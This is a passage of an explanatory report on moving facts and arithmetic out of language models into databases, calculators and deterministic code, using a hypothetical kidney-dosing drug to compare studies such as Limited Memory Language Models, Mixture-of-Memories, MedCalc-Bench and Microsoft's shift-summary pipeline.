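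The team then used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a text, as a rough check on whether the models' general language ability had changed. Models that memorised facts lost accuracy, and the loss was worst for small models and large sets of facts. Larger models lost less, but they too declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Models that learned to query the database kept almost all of their accuracy. With 500 facts, each of them retained at least 98% of its original score.

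The team also measured how far each model's next-token probabilities drifted from the original model's on 100 ordinary prompts. Memorising facts caused more drift as the number of facts grew, especially in small models, while learning to look them up caused little at any size.

Lookup was also much faster to teach. Once the set of facts was large enough to prompt lookup, the models learned to write queries in fewer than 20 training steps. Adding more facts did not increase that number, although it did make memorising take longer. Most of the damage that memorising did to HellaSwag scores came early, while the models were learning the bulk of the facts, so stopping a little short of full recall would not have avoided it.

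Lookup also has drawbacks. Training for it was sometimes unstable, and the team had to stop early to keep the models from losing ability. A model that has memorised a fact answers faster and with less computation, since it doesn't have to write a query or wait for a database.

The random facts in these experiments are also the hardest kind to store in weights. In a further test, the team made some facts predictable. With probability α, a person's value for an attribute followed from the family name, and otherwise it was random. At α = 1, all members of a family shared a birthplace, an address and an occupation. As α rose, the models needed fewer parameters to reach 95% recall, because they could learn one pattern instead of many separate facts. A warning shared by a whole class of drugs is like the family's address, and a model can store it with fewer parameters. Tarvoxil's threshold is closer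 to the random case, because little else about the drug determines the number.

Houliston and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may not reflect the complexity of real knowledge and that their proofs ignore the difficulty of training. They tested only recall of facts from a structured database. They did not test other tools or memory modules built into the model.

### Keeping facts out of the weights from the start

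A model fine-tuned to use a database still has everything it learned in its original training, including any old threshold for tarvoxil. Zhao and colleagues, at Cornell University, changed the original training so that the model would learn to look facts up instead of memorising them. They call these models Limited Memory Language Models, or LMLMs. The first version of their paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), called them "Large Memory" models. "Large" referred to a memory that included the database, whereas "Limited" refers to how little the model itself is meant to store.

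To annotate the training text, OpenAI's GPT-4o first went through a sample of passages and inserted a lookup wherever the text stated a fact about a named person, place or thing. "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" became "Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769". A second model, which the team had deliberately undertrained, then scored the lookups. The team discarded the worst 10%, which tended to be malformed, too specific or impossible to infer from the preceding text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the rest, and it annotated the full training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

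The facts from these lookups became the database. It holds 54.6 million triplets about 9.5 million entities, including whatever mistakes the annotating model made.

Next, the team trained new models on the annotated text with a change to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Normally the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. In an LMLM, some tokens do not count:

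L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

θ stands for the weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token. The factor mₜ is 0 for a lookup's returned value and closing marker, and 1 for everything else. In the Napoleon sentence, the date inside the brackets adds nothing to the loss, so training does not push the model to memorise it. The words "Napoleon, Birth Date" count towards the loss, which teaches the model to write the query. The date after the brackets also counts, but by then the model can copy it from the lookup.

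When the finished model writes text, it produces a marker that starts a lookup, followed by an entity and a relation (the paper's term for an attribute). Software converts this query into a vector, finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value, or the word "unknown" if nothing is similar enough. The model then continues writing. Matching by similarity allows a query for Napoleon's "Birthday" to find his "Birth Date", which helps because the database contains 8.5 million different relations. In a hospital, it might also return the entry for a different drug with a similar name, so a dosing table would need to match drug names exactly. A follow-up from July, *Co-LMLM* (2026), uses continuous queries, which are vectors instead of written words.

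### How well the Cornell models work

Zhao and colleagues compared the largest LMLM, which has 382 million parameters, with two other models. One was a model of the same design that they trained on the same text without lookups. The other was Meta's Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. FactScore measures the share of statements in model-written biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a factual sentence. The PopQA questions are about obscure subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month.

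| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| The same LMLM with the database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% | not given |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

The LMLM beat its twin on every test and came close to a model about 18 times its size on two of them. It was far ahead of both on obscure facts. It fell below its twin when the database was switched off, so most of its advantage came from the database. It still completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences, either because some answers are easy to guess or because masking did not keep every fact out of the weights.

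The comparison with the twin is more informative than the one with Llama 2, because Llama 2 learned from a broad mix of text, while the LMLM and its database were built entirely from Wikipedia, which these tests draw on heavily. But the twin was also at a disadvantage. It went through the text only eight times, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models need many more exposures to store a fact efficiently.

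The tests also helped the LMLM make lookups. On T-REx, the team forced a lookup at the missing word, and in the biographies they raised the probability of the markers that start and structure a lookup. The scores therefore show how useful the lookups were, but not how reliably the model would have made them without that help.

Some lookups went wrong. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the LMLM queried the database for the manager who had made him a regular player. The database returned "Japan national team", but the model wrote "Shinji Ono" instead. When the team examined 50 T-REx lookups by hand, 64% were exact matches. In 10%, the database had no entry for the fact, and in 18%, the sentence gave too little context for a proper query. The team also tried restricting the model to queries that exist in the database, which prevented malformed queries but lowered FactScore from 31.9%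 to 23.5%.

General language ability seemed unaffected: the model averaged 37.8% on five tests, and its twin averaged 37.7%. However, random guessing would score 30.7%, and models this small score so close to that level that a difference would be hard to see.

LMLMs also take more computation to build and are slower to run. Compared with training the twin, annotating the text took about 1.5 times as much computation, and training the LMLM took 1.7 times as much. The LMLM takes 2.2 times as long to generate each token.

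### Deleting and changing facts

If facts are stored in a database, deleting a row should make the model forget the fact in it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, by removing the facts about 5% of them. The goal is a model indistinguishable from one that was never trained on those facts. A statistical test compares the two models, and a p-value above 0.05 means it found no clear difference. A separate utility score measures how well the model still answers everything else.

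The main test used an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, adapted to use lookups. After the rows were deleted, it passed with a p-value of 0.31 and a utility of 0.55, which the deletion had not reduced. The best-known competing method, NPO, trains a model away from the unwanted answers. It also passed, with a p-value of 0.14, but its utility was only 0.45. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, kept a utility of 0.58 but failed to forget. The 382-million-parameter LMLM passed easily, with a p-value of 0.70 and a utility of 0.43. Part of the utility score works differently for models with lookups, so small gaps in utility between methods mean little.

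This test is easier than real life because its authors are invented. If a hospital buys a model from a vendor, the model's original training data may have included many copies of tarvoxil's old label, and deleting a row from the hospital's table would not remove that label from the model's weights.

Changing a fact is closer to what the hospital needs. In another test, the team replaced the database with an edited one and asked 1,000 questions that each depend on a chain of several facts. The 382-million-parameter LMLM answered 69.6% in line with the edited facts, compared with 61.8% for the best competing method, which used a 7-billion-parameter model. The LMLM's result is closer to a best case, because it used a clean database supplied with the benchmark and had been trained on similar questions.

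### Where retrieval of passages wins

Zhao and colleagues also compared an LMLM with their simple RAG system. Both used the GPT-2 design with 355 million parameters. The RAG system ran on OpenAI's original GPT-2, while the LMLM was their own model, trained on Wikipedia.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 15.2% | 28.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-2 with RAG | 20.1% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
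| LMLM | 23.9% | 58.7% | 52.0% |

RAG did clearly better on T-REx. The team thinks this is because the T-REx sentences come word for word from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia can find the exact sentence the model has to complete. The LMLM did better on the other two tests, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and often makes poor use of passages. The team expects RAG to improve with larger models trained to follow instructions. An LMLM could also use RAG. For example, a hospital could fetch the threshold from a table and the paragraph about dialysis from the label.

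### A store that accepts new facts at once

An LMLM requires training a new model or adapting an existing one. *Mixture-of-Memories* attaches a writable store to an existing model without changing its weights. Lu and colleagues also add two smaller networks, which adjust the model's predictions using knowledge from Wikipedia. Training these networks and the other parts took about 1,800 hours of processor time, but adding a fact afterwards needs no training.

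Each entry in the store contains a question, its answer and a record of the source. When a user asks a question, the system finds the entry whose question is most similar in meaning and wording. The search always returns an entry, so a small statistical model called a gate then estimates whether the stored answer is right. Its estimate is based on how good the match is, how much better it is than the next best, how many words the two questions share, whether similar entries agree, and the probability the language model assigns to the start of the stored answer.

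If the gate accepts, the system combines two sets of probabilities for each next token y:

p(y) = (1 − α) · p_model(y) + α · p_store(y)

The store gives the next token of its answer a probability of 1, and the store's weight, α, is 0.8, so that token's final probability is at least 0.8. A program that always picks the most probable token will therefore output exactly the stored answer and nothing else. The model cannot override this answer, whereas it sometimes fails to use a retrieved passage. If the gate blocks the store, α is 0 and the model answers without it.

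The gate makes this decision separately from the router, the network that weighs the other sources. Lu and colleagues also tried letting the router control the store, but the router had been trained while the store was empty or nearly empty, and had learned to give it little weight. With the router in control, the same stored facts raised scores on three sets of questions by only about 1 point, compared with about 8 points when the gate controlled the store.

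To test updates, the team took two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and chose 200 questions that each model got wrong and 200 that it got right. They wrote the answers to the first 200 into an empty store. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.5% to 99.5% for Mistral and 100% for Llama. Of the 400 answers that had been right, only one changed. Llama had correctly given 2017 as the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name*, and the store replaced it with "May 11, 2018", the answer to another question.

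The complete system also did well on ordinary questions, raising Mistral's average score across five sets from 32.1 to 37.1 and Llama's from 33.2 to 36.8. RAG raised Mistral's average to 33.4 but lowered Llama's to 30.3. The store had an advantage here because it held questions and answers from the training portions of the benchmarks, while RAG searched Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, where the answer depends on several facts, RAG with Mistral scored 29.8 and *Mixture-of-Memories* 23.0. However, *Mixture-of-Memories* produced its first token in 45 milliseconds, compared with 135 for RAG.

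The near-perfect update scores come from asking each question in exactly the words used to store it. The test did not cover rewordings like a doctor asking "Do I need to cut the tarvoxil if her eGFR is 38?" when a pharmacist had stored "What is the kidney threshold for tarvoxil?" Lu and colleagues also expect more wrong matches as the store grows and recommend the design for targeted updates rather than very large collections of facts.

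## The case for exact calculation outside the model

A database can store tarvoxil's threshold, but the assistant has to calculate a patient's kidney function from her age, weight and new blood test result. People who want calculation outside the model have the language model turn the request into a formal expression, which is a calculation written so that software can read it in only one way. Other software then evaluates the expression.

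A calculator outside the model can evaluate a single formula. For a calculation with several steps, the model can write a short program for an interpreter to run. A solver takes a list of conditions, such as a daily maximum and the tablet sizes in stock, and finds values that meet all of them.

### Getting the numbers out of the question

Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs called their design MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. Its router is a specialised neural network that chooses between modules called experts. Some experts are language models, and others are ordinary software, such as a calculator or a currency converter. A request that suits no expert goes to a general-purpose language model. Adding an expert requires retraining only the router, which takes relatively little work.

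A calculator needs two numbers and an operation, so it cannot use a sentence like "I lost one ball". The team tested whether a language model could reliably extract the numbers and the operation. They used a 7-billion-parameter model, left its weights unchanged, and trained only ten extra vectors that the software placed in front of each question.

In the first experiment, the training questions contained only one-digit numbers, and the test questions had numbers of up to nine digits. With the calculator doing the arithmetic, the system got every addition right and at least 98% of multiplications at every length. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no calculator, scored 100% on two-digit addition, 25.5% on four-digit addition and 9.3% on five-digit addition.

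Changes in wording caused more errors than longer numbers did. A model trained on numerals scored 15.6% when the questions spelled the numbers out, while one trained on spelled-out numbers scored 98.7% on numerals. A model trained on addition extracted fewer than half of the division problems correctly. The team concluded that the extraction step needs its own rigorous training and testing for each tool. Newer models read questions far better, but they can still pass the wrong number to a calculator.

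Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided language models (PAL) in 2022. In PAL, the model writes code instead of a single expression. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, credit that work with the idea of handing computation to a code interpreter. In their example, someone has 237 apples and gets 321 more. The model writes a line of code that adds the two numbers, and the interpreter returns 558. A longer program can store and reuse intermediate results, so the model does not have to carry them through its own text.

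### What current models calculate unaided

GPT-3's failures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems, 20 at each length. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, including their reasoning. The table shows the number of exact answers for six of the models.

| Model | Sums of 10–100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers (of 120) |
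|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

The three frontier models made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, far longer than anything in a dosing formula. Each model tried each problem once, so a difference of a few problems between two models means little. The paper mentions no tools in the set-up, though it does not state that they were switched off. The weaker models in the table failed mostly because they ran out of tokens.

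Much smaller models still get short multiplications wrong, which matters to a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications of numbers with one to four digits. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and got between 25% and 61% right. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a reader would have trouble spotting them. An error of that size would rarely change a dose, but it could raise a kidney function result of 29.8 above a threshold of 30.

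In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) argued that transformers cannot calculate exactly because of how they are built. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, although it could explain perfectly how to compare decimals. Zhang's argument does not cover models that reason in writing or use tools. The 2026 results come from models that reason, and they greatly weaken, in practice, the claim that a language model needs a calculator to multiply.

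### What a calculator still adds

One remaining reason to calculate outside the model is that models calculate well unaided only if they reason at length, which takes more computation. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with maximal reasoning, and 14.2% with minimal reasoning.

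*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) measured how extra reasoning affects accuracy and token use. On a set of basic number tasks with unusually long inputs, Gemini 3 scored 63.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.0% at its highest, but the average request grew from 293 tokens to 6,247, about 21 times as many. On shorter inputs, the extra reasoning lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%. These figures need some caution because the study has a single author and a few odd results. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 did better on word problems with an added clause than on the plain versions. Still, a calculator can do the same work using only one short line of text.

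A calculator can also offer a guarantee that test scores cannot. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, studied how models from 2025 went wrong when asked for only the sum of two numbers. Many mistakes occurred in columns that add up to 9 or 10, where a model may carry a one when it shouldn't, or fail to carry when it should. These mistakes looked like independent accidents. If each such column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability

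(1 − p)ⁿ

A sum of two random 1,000-digit numbers has about 190 such columns. If p is one in a thousand, a model would get about 83% of those sums right. It would almost never fail on a short sum, so it would look perfect on a test of a few hundred short problems.

Mohsenvand proves a more general limit. When a model can read its earlier steps as it calculates, as it can in written reasoning, no finite set of tests can show that its method works for problems of every length. For any such set, Mohsenvand constructs a model that passes every test but fails on a longer problem.

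Mohsenvand's own system avoids the problem while keeping the arithmetic inside a network. A model with 0.8 billion parameters takes three cells of a worksheet at a time and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary code writes these down and moves to the next cells. The model receives no other input, so only 2,446 different inputs are possible, and it passed Mohsenvand's check on all of them. If the surrounding code is correct, the system is therefore exact for numbers of any length. It answered all 220 problems in the comparison.

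A network can therefore do exact arithmetic itself, but this has two drawbacks that an ordinary calculator avoids. It is slow, with a division to ten decimal places taking a median of seven seconds on a laptop. Also, a version of the model trained to use the worksheet in conversation lost 5.8 points on school word problems.

The other main reason is that the calculation can be audited. A tool call leaves a record of the inputs, the formula and the result, so a pharmacist can check the inputs against the patient's notes and trust the rest. When GPT-6.1 Sol got a long sum wrong, its answer looked just like its correct ones, and the only way to find the mistake was to do the sum again. But the record covers only what the calculator did. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still made mistakes when it could run code, because it either didn't use the code or copied the result wrongly.

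### The table of sums

Kang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for tools, based on a model that only has to check sums. It sees statements of the form a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M, and must decide whether each is true. For M = 1,000, there are about two billion possible statements. The team measures how much the model has to memorise by the information its weights θ keep about its training examples X, given the task P. For a model that makes almost no mistakes, they state

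- without a tool: I(X; θ | P) = Ω(M³)
- with a tool that checks the sum: I(X; θ | P) = 0

The first line means the amount grows at least as fast as the cube of M. The second line holds because a model that passes every statement to the tool doesn't need to store any of them.

The second result assumes that the tool's verdict is always right and that the model always passes it on correctly. The first result applies only to a learner that treats each sum as a separate fact. A model that has learned the rule for addition doesn't need a table of sums, and Mohsenvand's model adds numbers of any length with a table of 242 entries. The argument is stronger for facts that follow no rule, such as drug thresholds, where Houliston and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

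Small models often behave as if they lacked the rule. When Kang and colleagues asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to check calculations on three-digit numbers, its accuracy fell sharply as the calculations got longer, while a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy held steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop.

The team then used this check to choose among answers. A small model writes several solutions to a problem, code rejects those with faulty calculations, and a second check scores the rest. With this method, the 1-billion-parameter model beat one with 8 billion on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smaller model had many attempts at each problem, so the tool explains only part of this result.

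### Wolfram's general-purpose tool

A hospital could connect its assistant to one calculator for each formula or to a single tool that covers many fields. Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the Wolfram Language and the Wolfram|Alpha answer engine, announced a tool of the second kind in February 2026. He calls the method computation-augmented generation in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*. The software computes new material while the model is writing and inserts it into the text, rather than fetching existing passages. Developers can connect it to an existing assistant, use a ready-made combination of model and tool, or call individual parts of it.

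Wolfram claims that the tool gives models the precise knowledge and "deep computation" that they lack. Wolfram sells the tool, and its announcement contains no measurements. Mohsenvand's results weaken the claim for simple arithmetic, which the best models now do well. The results do not address the tool's combination of algorithms and data from many fields, which Wolfram presents as its main advantage.

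### The right arithmetic on the wrong weight

The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates kidney function from the level of creatinine in the blood. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. The result, creatinine clearance, is in millilitres per minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Suppose the patient is an 80-year-old woman with a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL, and tarvoxil's label specifies a lower dose below 30 mL/min. She weighs about 60 kg, which her notes record as 132 pounds. In the right-hand column below, the model enters 132 in a field meant for kilograms.

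| Step | Correct weight | Pounds read as kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the calculator | 60 | 132 |
| (140 − 80) × weight | 3,600 | 7,920 |
| Divided by 72 × 1.5 = 108 | 33.3 | 73.3 |
| Multiplied by 0.85 | 28.3 mL/min | 62.3 mL/min |
| Compared with 30 | Below: lower dose | Above: full dose |

The arithmetic is exact in both columns, but the right-hand column leads to the full dose for a patient who should get less. A frontier model could do these sums without the calculator, so using it would not have improved accuracy here.

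A limit on plausible weights would not catch the error either, because some patients do weigh 132 kg. Other unit errors are easier to catch. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and in those units this patient's level would be about 133. Entering 133 as mg/dL gives a clearance of 0.3 mL/min, which is so low that a simple range check would catch the mistake.

A better design makes the model enter the unit along with the number. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model copies each measurement from the notes with its unit, and the calculator program does the conversion. If it received "132, pounds", the program would convert the weight to 59.9 kg and arrive at 28.3 mL/min. This design fails if the notes give no unit or the model enters the wrong one.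 But a pharmacist who reads "132 kg" in the record of the call, and knows that the patient is a small woman, can see the error at once.

### How often medical calculators give wrong answers

Zhong and colleagues tested their system on the corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, which covers 55 medical calculators. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each calculator from published rules. The team ran each program on eight training examples and let GPT-5.5 repair it up to four times. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read the patients' notes and filled in the values.

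The system answered 86.7% of 1,100 questions correctly. The best one-shot prompting, in which a model sees one worked example and does everything itself, scored 24 points lower. Qwen3-8B scored 17 points lower when the team trained it to answer without the programs.

About 13% of the final answers were still wrong, although the model had extracted 97.5% of the individual values correctly. A small error rate per value adds up, because the calculators need about six values each. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting six values right would be

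0.975⁶ ≈ 0.86

This is only a rough guide, since errors probably cluster in difficult notes and some wrong values do not change the answer. But it is close to the measured accuracy, and the team traced most of the remaining failures to misread notes and the benchmark's required answer formats.

Much of the benefit of a medical calculator comes from having the right formula. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* reports that the model GLM-4.6V scored 51.9% without the formula in its prompt and 81.5% with it. The paper attributes only 5 to 13 points to arithmetic. GLM-4.6V may have run some calculations as code in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the formula fairly well. A formula is a fact, so a hospital could also supply it by retrieval, but if the formula is written into a program, somebody can test the program once and reuse it for every patient.

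Calculators built for a specific task also seem to work better than general ones. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports that Goodell and colleagues gave language models a calculator made for each task. Wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for Llama-based systems and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based ones. The calculators worked better than letting the models look up the formula or write their own code, which suggests that a hospital with a few important formulas should have a separate calculator for each.

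Models make far more errors when nobody tells them which calculator to use or where to find the data. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) gave models 118 tasks with vague instructions and a database of patient records to search. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, got 33.9% of the calculations right. The 23 models tested made up medical knowledge, miscalculated, and often didn't use the tools. Newer models may do better, but a doctor's question about a dose is more like these tasks than like a question that names the formula.

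A calculator can itself be wrong, as the errors in MedCalc-Bench's own programs showed. In *AgentMD*, a language model wrote more than 2,000 medical calculators from the abstracts of published papers. The team examined 100 of them by hand, and these passed 91.6% of their tests. The most common fault in the calculating logic was that a calculator had no program that would run, which a hospital would notice on first use. But a program with a wrong coefficient would run normally, so the hospital would need test cases with known answers to find the mistake.

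## The case for letting ordinary software own the output

A hospital can prevent some of these errors by having ordinary code, rather than the model, fill in the calculator's fields. If the patient's electronic record has separate fields for weight and its unit, code can copy both into the formula, so the model can't mistake 132 pounds for 132 kilograms. A stricter view holds that the model should never write a value that software can copy or compute. The model should make only bounded judgements, such as whether the patient was dehydrated, and code should assemble the reply.

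The rule covers copying because models make mistakes even at that. *AI-rithmetic* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro miscopied results from its own code. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) distinguishes between copying a value wrongly from a table and leaving one out. A pharmacist who checks each number in the answer against the table can spot a wrong value but may miss an omitted one, because it isn't in the answer.

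### Microsoft's shift summaries

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (post, June 2026) describes how the team rebuilt a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into structured summaries. The prototype's main problem was omissions. The next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail all depended on certain sections of the summary.

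At first, the team gave the model the whole log in one prompt and asked for the whole summary in JSON, a common format for structured data. Every output was valid JSON, but none had all the required sections filled in. Some sections lacked their subfields, and others were empty lists. An incoming crew could have read such a summary and thought the shift had been quiet, when the model had dropped the events.

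The team then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet, next to its source in the log. They checked whether each field corresponded one-to-one to a value already in the log. This took a few hours, and more than half of the fields passed.

| Who fills the field | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Time of an event, ID of a log entry, severity set by the operator, the operator's description | The one correct value is already in the log |
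| Model | Type of event, whether a problem was still active, identifiers mentioned in free text, follow-up tasks in the handover note | The field needs interpretation |

They saved the result as a registry, a file that labels each field either "deterministic", which bars the model from filling it, or "llm_required". The new pipeline follows the registry in four passes:

1. **Extraction.** Software copies the deterministic fields from the log and arranges the events in order of time. An automated test can confirm that each severity in the output equals the one in the log.
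2. **Judgement.** The model receives the log and the timeline. It decides which section each entry belongs in and fills the fields that need interpretation. Every answer carries the ID of the log entry it concerns.
3. **Merge.** Software matches the model's answers to the copied records by ID and builds the summary.
4. **Evidence mapping.** The model reads the finished summary, links each conclusion to the log entries behind it, and states how confident it is.

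### How the merge protects a value

The third pass enforces the rule. In the dosing assistant, it could look like this:

```python
COPIED = ["id", "threshold", "weight", "creatinine"]

def merge(source, answer, violations):
    record = {}
    for field in COPIED:
        record[field] = source[field]
        if field in answer and answer[field] != source[field]:
            violations.append((source["id"], field, source[field], answer[field]))
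    verdict = answer.get("dehydrated")
    record["dehydrated"] = verdict if verdict in ("yes", "no") else "unclear"
    return record
```

Suppose the hospital's table gives tarvoxil's threshold as 30, and the model returns 50, perhaps from an old label. The record keeps 30, because the line of code that fills the field reads only from the table. The code also adds both numbers to a list of violations, so an engineer can see what the model would have written. Microsoft's merge does the same. Telling the model in the prompt not to change the threshold would be weaker, since the model might not comply.

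The model's answer about dehydration enters the record only as one of three words. If the model gives no answer, or a long explanation, the code records "unclear". An article on DZone, a site for software developers, describes a similar rule in a pipeline that selects documents for a digest. Every field that later code reads has a fixed list of permitted values. The model also writes a rationale and a one-sentence summary for each document, but no code acts on either. The pipeline saves a verdict for each rejection, so engineers can tell whether the model rejected a missing document or never received it.

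### What Microsoft's 100% measured

Microsoft's team ran 15 synthetic shift logs through the new pipeline. At first, 7 of the 15 summaries (47%) met the schema, which specifies the sections and fields a summary must contain. In every failing case, the operator had logged no system conditions during the shift, so the pipeline left some sections empty, which the schema did not allow. The team fixed this by having code add an entry to record what the system had examined and that it had found nothing. Compliance rose to 73% and then to 100%.

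The gains after 47% therefore came from code that reports when something is absent, and did not require better judgement from the model. This could hide a missed follow-up task. If the model returns no tasks, the code states that nothing was identified and records the number of conditions and the length of the handover note it reviewed. If the model overlooked a task in that note, the summary would still pass the schema check, and the next crew would read that there was nothing to do.

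The original 0% is also a weak baseline. According to Backend Engineering Essentials' *LLM Output Parsing and Structured Extraction Reliability*, some vendors' interfaces can force a model's output to follow a schema, though rules about the subject matter still need separate checks. Microsoft does not mention trying this with the single prompt. Enforcing a schema would probably have put every section in place, even if the model had left some empty.

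Microsoft also reports that compliance stayed at 100% when the team switched to a different foundation model, and concludes that the division between software and model does not depend on the choice of model. The post names neither model and does not give the number of runs. The test was also easy to pass, because code creates the required sections whatever the model does, and a new model could fail only by leaving out an answer. A model that put half the events in the wrong category could still have scored 100%.

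The team acknowledges that it used no real operational data and did not check its classification of the fields against what subject experts would expect. It describes evidence mapping as the newest and least validated pass. The post does show that the copied fields matched the log in every test, as they should when code copies them.

The vendor Thunk.AI did measure correctness in a test of how models process reports of side effects for a fictional drug company. *Thunk.AI Publishes Open Benchmark for AI Automation in Pharmacovigilance Case Intake* compares a structured workflow on Thunk.AI's platform with having the model carry out the whole seven-step procedure in a single step. The score gives more weight to errors with worse consequences.

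| Model | Single step | Structured workflow |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1 | 88.1% | 97.9% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 92.1% | 98.5% |
| muse-spark-1.3 | 95.4% | 99.8% |

Over 225 runs, the workflow made 2 safety errors, compared with 23 for the single step. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 7.3 points to 1.9, which is better evidence than Microsoft's that structure makes the choice of model matter less. But Thunk.AI sells the platform and wrote the test. It also ran the first two models with little or no reasoning, which may have hurt their results more in the single step. And the test compares a whole platform with a single step, so some or all of the gain may come from giving the model smaller tasks rather than from letting code own the values.

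### Rules that experts can edit

Someone still has to write the rule that turns the patient's data into a dose. If a programmer buries it in code, the pharmacist who understands the rule can't easily check or change it. A decision table puts it in a form that both can read. Each row is a rule, with conditions on the inputs and a result. For tarvoxil, it might look like this:

| Rule | Dehydrated at the blood test? | On dialysis? | Clearance (mL/min) | Result |
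|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes or unclear | Any | Any | Repeat the blood test |
| 2 | No | Yes | Any | Full dose |
| 3 | No | No | Below 30 | Half dose |
| 4 | No | No | 30 or above | Full dose |

The model answers the question in the second column. Code copies the dialysis status from the record and calculates the clearance, and a program called a decision engine finds the matching row. When the manufacturer revises the threshold, the pharmacist changes the number in rules 3 and 4.

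Decision Model and Notation (DMN), an industry standard from the Object Management Group, defines how to write such tables so that different engines can run them. Under its default setting, no case may match more than one row. Software can check a table for overlaps and gaps before anyone uses it, but it can't do this for a rule written as a paragraph in a prompt. If the pharmacist had written "above 30" in rule 4, for example, a patient with a clearance of exactly 30 would match no rule, and the software could report the gap.

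In *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, a talk at the QCon AI conference in Boston in 2026, Porcelli recommends combining Decision Model and Notation (DMN) with language models. Business leaders then own the logic of a decision, while engineers maintain the system around it. The model calls the decision table as a tool instead of interpreting the rules itself. This avoids the risk that a model paraphrasing a policy from its prompt may apply it differently on two occasions. It also makes accountability clearer, because the person who approved a rule is responsible if it is wrong.

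A wrong "no" about dehydration still leads to the wrong row, and the table covers only the conditions its writers thought of. Rules that block a dose above the maximum are a separate safeguard.

### Values that exist only in prose

Microsoft's field test works best when the input is already structured. Much of a hospital's information about a patient is in letters and free-text notes, where software cannot simply copy a value. Microsoft's registry has the model extract identifiers from free-text descriptions, which is close to the copying that the strict rule forbids.

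A milder version of the rule lets the model extract such values once and has code check everything afterwards. *LLM Reliability and Guardrails* describes a tool that does this with the text of bills. The AI model Claude extracts dollar amounts and account names, and only ordinary code handles the data after that. In the dosing case, code could at least confirm that the weight the model reports appears somewhere in the notes. Government accounts allow a stronger check than a single value like a patient's weight because, as *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) points out, their columns must add up to the totals printed at higher levels. Code can use those totals to test the extracted figures and narrow down where an error lies.

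Engineers therefore often add layers that use a language model to check a language model. In voting, the system asks the same question several times and compares the answers. In self-correction, the model reviews its own answer. Such layers can do two different things with a wrong value, correct it or hold it back, and a single accuracy figure hides the difference. Two measures are needed:

accuracy = correct records released ÷ all records released

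yield = correct records released ÷ all records received

Suppose a hospital wants the weights of 100 patients, and a model that reads them from the notes gets 80 right. The second row below adds a layer that holds back 25 doubtful records, of which 18 are wrong and 7 are right. In the third row, software copies the weights of 75 patients from a structured field, where they are all correct, and the model reads only the other 25, again getting 80% right. This row has no layer to hold back doubtful records.

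| System | Released | Correct | Accuracy | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
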